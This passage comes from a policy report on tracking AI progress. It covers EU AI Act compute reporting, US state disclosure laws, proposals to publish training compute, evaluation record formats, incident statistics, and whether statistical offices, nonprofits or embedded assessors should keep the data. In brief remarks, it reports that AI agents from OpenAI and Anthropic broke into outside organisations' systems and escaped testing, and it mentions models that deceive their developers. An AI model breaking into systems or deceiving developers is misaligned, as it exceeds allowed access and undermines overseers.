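Models that a company keeps for its own use may never be disclosed. The Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this exclusion a structural gap. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) argues that the Act may still cover unreleased models. The question has become urgent since AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is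 investigating both companies and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By the end of August, the Commission had confirmed sending requests for information to leading developers. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients and says the full list isn't public.

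The threshold may change. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and energy reporting among the topics set aside. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the list of models would immediately shrink, and counts of large models based on it would fall even if training hadn't changed.

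### How the EU counts compute

Under the guidelines, developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The result is similar to Epoch AI's training compute figure, but the two differ in how they handle synthetic data.

| Compute used for | EU figure for large models | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Counted | Counted |
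| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | No rule for adding it |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | May be left out | No rule for adding it |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | May be left out | Left out |
| Exploratory research | May be left out | Left out |
| Operations on shorter numbers | Same as any other | Same as any other |

Synthetic data can make the EU figure many times the database's. In the earlier example of a small model trained on a larger one's text, generating each token took 20 FLOP per parameter of the small model and training on it took six. The EU figure would include all 26 and the database's only the six, a ratio of 4.3. In the guidelines' example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. If the small model's training text were selected at that rate, generation would take 200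 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, and the EU figure would be 34 times the database's. Filling gaps in Epoch AI's series with EU figures could therefore create a jump larger than the widest error that Epoch AI allows for.

Developers may use either the hardware method or the operation count, provided that they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the actual figure should therefore be between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵. Differences in method can go unnoticed within this margin. A developer that wrongly included a second forward pass would report four units of compute instead of three, an error of 25% of the reported figure, which is within the limit.

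Even so, numbers of this quality would greatly improve estimates of the trend. Suppose two reports a year apart show 4.3-fold growth, and each is wrong by up to 30%. True growth could be from 2.3-fold to 8.0-fold, a range too wide to be much use. If reports three years apart imply the same yearly rate, the range narrows to between 3.5-fold and 5.3-fold, because the errors don't accumulate as the series gets longer, as long as the reporting rules stay the same.

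The guidelines aren't binding on developers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. There is no technical standard to replace them. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission hasn't yet asked Europe's standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

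### State laws and bills in Congress

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later retraining. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that gives its release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. The report doesn't have to state the amount of compute, but if the law requires a report for a model, that model must have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. These reports could help check Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 such models by the start of 2027, at least for companies that comply with California law.

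New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days SB 53 normally allows. Illinois has passed a law that refers to developing models as well as releasing them, but Huxiu points out that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer describes three major proposals as of early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. If the results were published, they could provide test scores that don't come from the developers. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, so a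 public list of approvals would include nearly every advanced model on the American market.

| Rule | What developers report | Who sees it | Database field it could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Compute estimate and method | Commission | Training compute |
| EU technical documentation | Operations, training time, energy | Authorities, on request | Training time, energy |
| EU training summary | Types and sources of data | Public | Dataset description |
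| EU list of systemic-risk models | Nothing further | Public | Probably above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| SB 53 release report | Release date, languages, outputs, uses | Public | Release date, minimum compute |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act incident reports | Serious safety incidents | State agencies | Incident count |
| Bills in Congress | Access for evaluations | Depends on the final text | Test scores, release approval |

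### The proposal to publish training compute

On 7 December 2026 Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argued that AI companies should publish how much compute they use to train their models, and that the law should require it. Their first premise is that the companies' leaders have already accepted the principle of transparency. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the public deserved to know what was going on. These statements make it awkward for the companies to refuse, but they don't show that compute is the right thing to publish.

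The second premise, described earlier, is that people need to know whether progress comes from more compute or from better methods. Ritchie and colleagues compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when growth from more workers and longer hours had an obvious limit, while growth from better machines had much more room to continue. Their third premise is that outsiders can't currently distinguish these two sources of progress, because so many compute figures are missing or very uncertain.

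The last premise is that companies could publish the numbers immediately. Reporting on security incidents or safety tests takes time to organise, but companies already know their compute, and Ritchie adds that regulators require them to know it. The EU rules strongly support this premise, since a company that has notified the Commission has already written down a number and explained how it was calculated.

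Publication would give a useful, though inexact, answer to the question about methods. In the earlier example, better methods accounted for a factor of five. With an error of up to 30% in both compute figures, the factor would lie between 2.7 and 9.3. That range is narrow enough to show that methods mattered a lot, while the least certain of today's estimates are too imprecise to show this.

#### Are the numbers comparable?

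One reader of Ritchie's article replied that companies count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on a newer system. The differences in counting are a good reason to publish the counting rule with the number, and the EU's rules already provide one. Companies could also split the total into pretraining, later training and synthetic data, so that an analyst could calculate either the EU figure or Epoch AI's.

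The second point is harder to answer, because a shared rule makes the totals consistent but doesn't make the operations equally valuable. Publishing the number format and chip type would let analysts adjust for this. But a factor of two or three from number formats is much smaller than the current uncertainty about many leading models' totals.

#### Would they reveal trade secrets?

Lawyers raise the same objection to the EU's documentation rules. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* warns that disclosure may expose methods and datasets that developers would otherwise protect.

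A compute total reveals little about how a company built a model. By the short formula, 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean 400 billion parameters trained on 9.6 trillion tokens, or 100 billion trained on 38 trillion. A competitor that learned the number of tokens from another source could work out the number of parameters, but still wouldn't know what the data were or how the company had trained on them. The total does reveal efficiency. If a company matched its rivals with a tenth of their compute, they would know there was a more efficient method to look for.

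This drawback is real, but companies could reduce it by rounding the compute figure or publishing it a year late. A delay would have little effect on measurements of the long-run trend, but people would be unable to tell whether growth had recently slowed, which is one of the main reasons to want the data. Some developers have published their compute anyway, including Meta for Llama 3.

Giving the numbers only to regulators would avoid the problem, but then outsiders couldn't check what officials concluded from them. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists outside the companies can form their own views and judge the evaluators. She also observes that AI companies mostly learn about each other's work through public documents, because sharing details in private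 is legally and socially difficult. This supports publishing safety evidence, but companies worry about competitors learning from published compute figures in the same way.

#### Does compute still matter?

The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and the proxy gets worse as methods improve. Although this is a good objection to using compute as a legal threshold, publishing the figure is still useful because nobody can measure how much methods have improved without knowing how much compute the developer used.

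The objection is stronger if the work moves out of the training run. The EU figure leaves out exploratory research, so it would show that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 but not that OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5. Two proposals from November 2026 would cover this spending. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the log a company would need. Each entry gives the type of work, the user, the chip type, the chip-hours, the model and the data. In the sample entry, a researcher uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to train a model on a collection of web text.

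Both proposals are meant to verify a deliberate slowdown in AI development, which would give companies a motive to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Companies have less reason to cheat when the data is used for statistics rather than to enforce a limit, so a simpler log might be good enough for tracking trends. But that log would take much longer to set up than publishing one number per model, which companies could do now.

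### What voluntary standards have achieved

The oldest widely used format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. Model cards are useful for learning about one model but less useful for tracking trends, because developers choose which tests to report and how to describe them. Two complete cards may have no comparable numbers.

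*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute and how their models are used. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

The fall probably overstates how much individual companies changed. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies score 50 and three newcomers score 15, the average drops to 42 even though no company has become less open. A fairer comparison would use only the companies scored in both editions and the indicators that stayed the same. The scores also cover many kinds of disclosure, so a company could gain points without publishing anything that helps measure trends.

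Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has drafted recommendations on what companies should say about AI in their financial and other public reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains the reasoning behind them. Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope advises it. They want companies to first decide who a report is for and what decision it should inform. For example, benchmark scores may help a researcher but mean little to most investors.

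Their advice on quality, which is more relevant to trend data, is that companies should report on a regular schedule, in standard formats, and with the same methods and boundaries from year to year. A company that followed this advice would recalculate its earlier revenue if it changed how it counted partner sales. But the recommendations are voluntary and written largely with investors in mind, so they are unlikely to produce a compute figure for every model.

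### The fields of an evaluation record

Test results need a shared format even when companies are willing to publish them. Every Eval Ever, from the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, stores each result as a structured file that software can read. People can convert logs from common testing programs or enter results from papers and leaderboards. The table shows the main information in a record, with invented values for one of the Llama 3.2 models whose MMLU-Pro scores were hard to match.

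| Information | Invented value | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date retrieved | A public leaderboard, 3 August 2026 | The leaderboard may later revise the score |
| Who ran the test | An organisation independent of the developer | Developers may publish only good results |
| Model | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | "Llama 3.2" alone could mean several sizes |
| Where the model ran | The tester's own computers | A hosting company may have altered it |
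| Benchmark | MMLU-Pro, full test set | A subset could be easier |
| Settings | At most 4,096 tokens per answer | More room to reason can raise a score |
| Metric | Share correct, from 0 to 1, higher is better | Another test may report errors instead |
| Result | 0.35, standard error 0.004 | Small differences may be chance |

A record can also link to a second file with the model's answer to each question. An analyst could use that file to remove faulty questions and recalculate the score, or to check whether two models fail on the same questions. Developers of closed models and owners of private tests will often refuse to release it.

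Even a small record would prevent many of the matching errors that *Evaluation Cards* found, because the tester knows which model and metric the result belongs to and doesn't have to guess from a name. But a shared format can't fill in details that nobody recorded. If a company's announcement gives a score without the token limit, that field will be blank, and two such scores will be no easier to compare.

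### What incident counts measure

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The count relies on press reports, so it depends on how many incidents journalists cover as well as how many occur. If 2,000 incidents had happened in each year, an increase in press coverage from 12% to 18% of them would have produced almost the same rise. More people also used AI in 2025, so the number of incidents could have risen even if each use had become safer.

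Mandatory reporting can give regulators information they would otherwise miss, as it has in US road safety. In 2021 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to report crashes in which a driver-assistance system had been on within the previous 30 seconds. It had previously learned of such crashes mainly from news stories and complaints. Carmakers reported 392 crashes in the first ten and a half months, 273 of them involving Teslas. These counts didn't prove that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and its cars send crash data to the company automatically. Other carmakers may never learn of a crash unless the driver tells them, and they can report only the crashes they know about.

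The new AI laws will have the same limitation, and they define incidents much more narrowly than the press-based count does. SB 53 mostly covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that follow a loss of control or theft of model parameters, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A model that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone may not qualify, and a deepfake scam almost certainly doesn't. Because the definitions differ, California could receive very few reports in a year when the press covers hundreds of incidents, and both counts could be correct.

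California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives every year from 2027. Analysts should treat it as a new series, separate from the AI Index's count, because joining the two would make incidents appear to fall sharply. The summary would be more informative if it also gave the number of companies that filed reports and how long they took to discover each incident. Companies will probably get better at detecting incidents in the first few years, so an early rise in reports could be a good sign.

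## Who should keep the record

Disclosure laws will produce more data, but someone still has to collect, correct and publish it for decades. The candidates are government institutes that test AI, statistical offices, nonprofits, universities, and external assessors who work inside AI companies.

| Keeper | Access to private data | Independence from AI companies | Continuity | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
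| Government institute | Some, mostly by agreement | Good, but ministers set its aims | Uncertain | Weeks to months | High |
| Statistical office | Potentially wide, under confidentiality law | Strong | Decades | Months to years | High, though many surveys already exist |
| Nonprofit or university | Little | Depends on its funders | Depends on grants and key staff | Days to months | Moderate |
| Assessor inside a company | The most | Weak, because the company controls access | Weeks or months so far | Months | Small teams of scarce experts |

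### The 2021 case for government monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should do much of this work themselves. Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow and irregular, so products such as face recognition and deepfakes took them by surprise. The research behind those products had been public for years, so a government that continuously tracked papers, benchmark scores and computing power could have prepared for them.

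Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. In 2018 the Gender Shades study found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and also found differences between demographic groups. Both were audits at a single point in time, so neither could show whether the systems were getting fairer. Gender Shades had built on a dataset and method from NIST, and this kind of reuse is a good argument for public measurement.

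Under the proposal, governments could pay outsiders for parts of the work but would set the aims and keep the core datasets. Whittlestone and Clark warn that a new measurement body could easily produce figures that no policymaker needs. They therefore suggest starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a specific policy question. Much of what they proposed now exists in some form, though often outside government:

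| Pilot project proposed in 2021 | Main sources today |
|---|---|
| Compare countries' AI research | OECD, Stanford HAI |
| Hold competitions to measure progress in areas such as robotics and security flaws | Tests by government institutes and private groups |
| Track adoption by industry | Census Bureau, Eurostat |
| Count cases of harm | Private databases built on press reports |
| Track who controls talent and computing power | Zeki for talent, Epoch AI for computing power |

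The OECD's AI observatory was already comparing countries when Whittlestone and Clark wrote. Since then, Britain has set up its AI Security Institute and the United States CAISI, and both bodies test advanced models. Governments also back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by outside scientists. But even this report relies on a nonprofit, Epoch AI, for the data in its chart of training compute, one of the most important trends.

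In a footnote to their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information, only what an ordinary customer could get. That limit was reasonable a year after OpenAI had published its compute estimate for GPT-3, but information available to customers would not fill the gaps in today's data. *The Closing Window* instead calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for whistleblower protection.

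Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that, if governments did too little, companies would fund measurement that served narrow commercial interests. This has partly happened. AI companies, including Anthropic, where Clark worked when he made the prediction, now publish several of the most-quoted series, although some of their figures are unflattering to them.

Government bodies can change course too. The British institute and CAISI both began as AI safety institutes and changed their names in 2025. Their international network, founded in November 2024, has also dropped "safety" from its name. The ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) describes its work as refocused on the science of evaluation. That should help measurement, but the network kept its original purpose for less than two years.

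### What statistical offices could add

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, has no separate entry for AI in its accounts. BEA's *Research Spotlight* describes a paper by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels, who had to estimate AI's economic impact indirectly from data on whole industries.

In January 2026 the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed a plan for US statistics in Brookings' *Counting AI*. Its first part is a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea they credit to the policy group SeedAI. It would work in three steps:

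1. AI companies, which already meter how much their customers use, convert the usage to a common unit called the normalized token equivalent.
2. They add up the usage by customers' industry and region, and remove anything that identifies a customer.
3. Statistical agencies combine these totals with surveys of firms and workers, and update the index as new data arrive.

NIST would write the rules for counting tokens, and a task force drawn from several agencies would run the index.

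Combining the two kinds of data would separate growth in the number of users from growth in use per user. Suppose a survey finds that the share of firms using AI in an industry rises from 20% to 24% in a year, while the companies' records show that the industry's token use has tripled. The number of users has grown 1.2-fold, so average use per user has grown 2.5-fold (3 ÷ 1.2). The survey alone would suggest slow growth, and the token count alone wouldn't show how much of the growth came from new users.

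The index's weak point is its common unit. If a new model writes three times as many tokens to reason through the same request, the index could triple without anyone getting more done. Changing the conversion rate for each new model would fix that, but each change could make earlier and later figures hard to compare. Like any usage log, the index would miss the use of open-weight models that firms run themselves. Usage through resellers would also be hard to classify. If a software company builds Claude into a product for hospitals, the usage may count towards software instead of health care.

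The Economic Innovation Group proposes data-sharing agreements that would let statistical agencies study the firms that use AI, including their employment and productivity, within a nationally representative sample. An agency would probably need AI companies' customer lists to do this, and the companies would be reluctant to give those to most organisations. A statistical office is better placed to receive them because it already holds confidential business records and can match the customers to its register of firms. This matching could settle much of the dispute between Ramp and the Census Bureau about how many firms pay for AI.

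According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*, Congress attached a directive to the 2026 budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's economic effects, including jobs lost and created. Nine senators from both parties later sent a letter naming three existing surveys the government could use. Adding questions to these would be cheaper than starting a new survey, though employees would still overlook some of the AI they use.

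#### A separate account for AI

The second part of Makridis and Brynjolfsson's plan would bring AI into the national accounts, partly through satellite accounts, which are tables that follow the same framework as GDP but don't change the main figure. BEA has published one for the digital economy. An AI version could separate spending on AI chips and data centres from other investment. Makridis and Brynjolfsson also want to value the time that AI saves people at home.

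Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, urge statistical agencies to start a satellite account for AI now. They estimate that the American AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Although the sector is less than 1% of the economy, applying that rate directly could add several percentage points to GDP growth. The largest part of the increase comes from better methods, which are hard to measure. A satellite account would let statisticians publish and revise such a number without putting the reliability of the GDP figures at risk.

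#### A lesson from GDP

The history of GDP shows that statistical agencies can be slow to change their definitions but can sometimes apply new ones to past years. American statisticians did not count software as investment until 1999, or research and development until 2013. But when BEA added research and development, it recalculated GDP back to 1929, so the new definition caused no break in the series. This was possible largely because surveys had recorded that spending separately for decades. The Census Bureau could not do the same when it reworded its AI question, because it had no earlier answers to the new wording.

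Nobody knows which definition of training compute or AI use people will want in 2040, so whoever keeps the record should store the parts of each total separately, as the surveys of research spending did.

### Who pays the nonprofits

Nonprofits and universities are much faster than statistical offices, but they depend on whoever funds them. Epoch AI has relied mostly on philanthropic grants and on some paid work for companies. Technology companies helped fund the AI Index at the start and still have staff on its steering committee.

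METR has stricter rules. It relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, the companies give it extensive free access to their models. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Philanthropy can pay for measurement on a large scale, but no law obliges donors to continue. METR also discloses that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but any small organisation that holds companies' secrets will need good security.

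Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, shows how company funding can damage trust. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open.

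No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI also later published a result that was awkward for its funder, OpenAI. In its April 2025 test, the public version of o3 scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. The two tests used different versions of o3 and probably different amounts of computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that the first score was wrong. Epoch AI evidently kept some independence, but because OpenAI's role was secret, readers could not take it into account when they first saw the benchmark.

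*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that AI companies, governments and donors all fund nonprofit auditors. No auditor should depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board. Auditors would also commit to publishing their results when a model launches. Mixed funding makes it easier for an auditor to refuse a company's terms, though for FrontierMath, a rule against secret funding would have helped more.

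### When a tracker stops

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, started collecting benchmark results from across AI in a public file that outsiders could improve. Peter Eckersley, who led the project, left the following year, and the updates stopped.

Papers with Code lasted longer and became far more widely used. The site linked research papers to their code and test scores, and had thousands of tables showing the best results over time. Meta, its owner since 2019, closed it in July 2025 and redirected visitors to GitHub. Copies of the data survive, but the original tables no longer get new results, and links to them in older papers no longer work. Another group could start again from the copies, but it might not know why the old editors had accepted one score and rejected another, so its additions might follow different rules.

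Sometimes a company stops measuring because the results are disappointing. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon held a yearly contest in which robots picked items and put them on shelves. Whittlestone and Clark understood that Amazon ended the contest because progress had been slower than hoped. If companies often drop tests for this reason, the fields with disappointing progress will have the shortest records, and an average of the surviving records would make AI progress look faster than it was.

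Public bodies with a legal duty to publish are less likely than private trackers to stop publishing when one person leaves or an owner loses interest. Private trackers can reduce the damage from a closure by using an open licence, keeping dated copies and writing down the reasons for difficult decisions. These steps take little work while a project is running but are hard to do after it closes.

### Assessors inside AI companies

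In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Assessors can instead examine this material and publish their conclusions. This only partly replaces publication for people tracking trends, since a conclusion about compute doesn't give them the missing figure to record in a database.

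OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. The published terms vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | A few models, selected tests, records and safety documents |
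| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Can explain its working conditions and limits | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

#### What METR could publish

METR previously worked under stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether, though it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, METR can publish without a veto, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Yet Anthropic cut far more from METR's November report on the pace of AI research, probably because that report drew on much more sensitive material than the earlier review, which relied only on a company report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an assessor's independence,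 because assessors with better access see more material that may need redacting.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. That is about 28 weeks of work for one person, so repeating the study every year would need few people. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

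Anthropic dropped one planned part of the study before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was a check of how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Outside researchers had proposed regular audits of this kind, and the first result could have started a new series. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

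#### Are the assessors independent enough?

When Anthropic's chief executive promised the programme in September, he compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would treat many such ties as conflicts of interest, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

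The last point is the strongest because an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement, unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator. Measuring a trend takes less authority than restraining a company, but it does require coming back to measure the same thing again. Even a single visit can lose part of its scope, as happened when Anthropic decided to drop the compute check.

OpenAI's programme has drawn similar criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI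 replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't already approved.

Some of the terms help readers see where the evidence is incomplete. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the pilot's limits an essential part of the agreement. But Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, so any public series from its work would lag behind what OpenAI has already built.

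#### From access to evidence

Giving evaluators access is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. It adds that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it.

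Repeatability matters most for trend data. Suppose assessors find that AI leads 26% of research tasks one year and 40% the next. If the company changed which tasks they could see, the two figures may cover different work, even if access was good both times. A short written protocol that keeps the same sample and definitions for every visit would improve the trend data more than a longer visit under new rules. The protocol would also let a second team repeat the measurement.

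### The case against a single official body

The first problem with giving one official body legal access to everything and letting it publish the numbers is capture, in which the people an agency is supposed to watch come to influence its decisions. The body would need company staff to explain the data and would compete with the same companies for experts. Whittlestone and Clark worry that industry will capture standards if governments stay out, but a government agency can also be captured, including by politicians who want to show that their country is ahead. If no one else had the data, outsiders would have little chance of noticing the capture.

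An official body would probably also be slow. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes gaps in how official statistics handle AI's quality and cross-border inputs, and Corrado (2025) discusses one of its complaints under the heading "It takes too long". Basis Point Insight's *Measuring AI’s Economic Impact* points out that steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics. Part of that delay was in the economy itself, because factories took a long time to reorganise around the new machines. AI models, though, can go through several generations between rounds of Britain's Management and Expectations Survey, which has begun to ask firms about AI but takes place only every three years.

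The third problem is fixing a definition too early, since laws and official data series are harder to change than a nonprofit's website. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments could follow progress in language processing with SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests. Models had passed its human baseline that January, seven months before the proposal appeared. If a government had written SuperGLUE into law as its measure of language ability, that measure would have stayed flat through the years when ChatGPT and its successors appeared. Whittlestone and Clark did not propose anything so rigid.

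These objections are much weaker if the official body has a narrower job. Statistical offices are well suited to measuring adoption and spending, where definitions can last for years and confidential records matter most. A government institute could receive compute reports and publish totals under a fixed rule. Nonprofits and universities could keep replacing benchmarks as models become too capable for them, and assessors could check the companies' internal figures.

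Some overlap would still be worth funding if the groups collect their own data, as Ramp and the Census Bureau did for AI adoption. Their disagreement drew attention to a flaw in the Census question.
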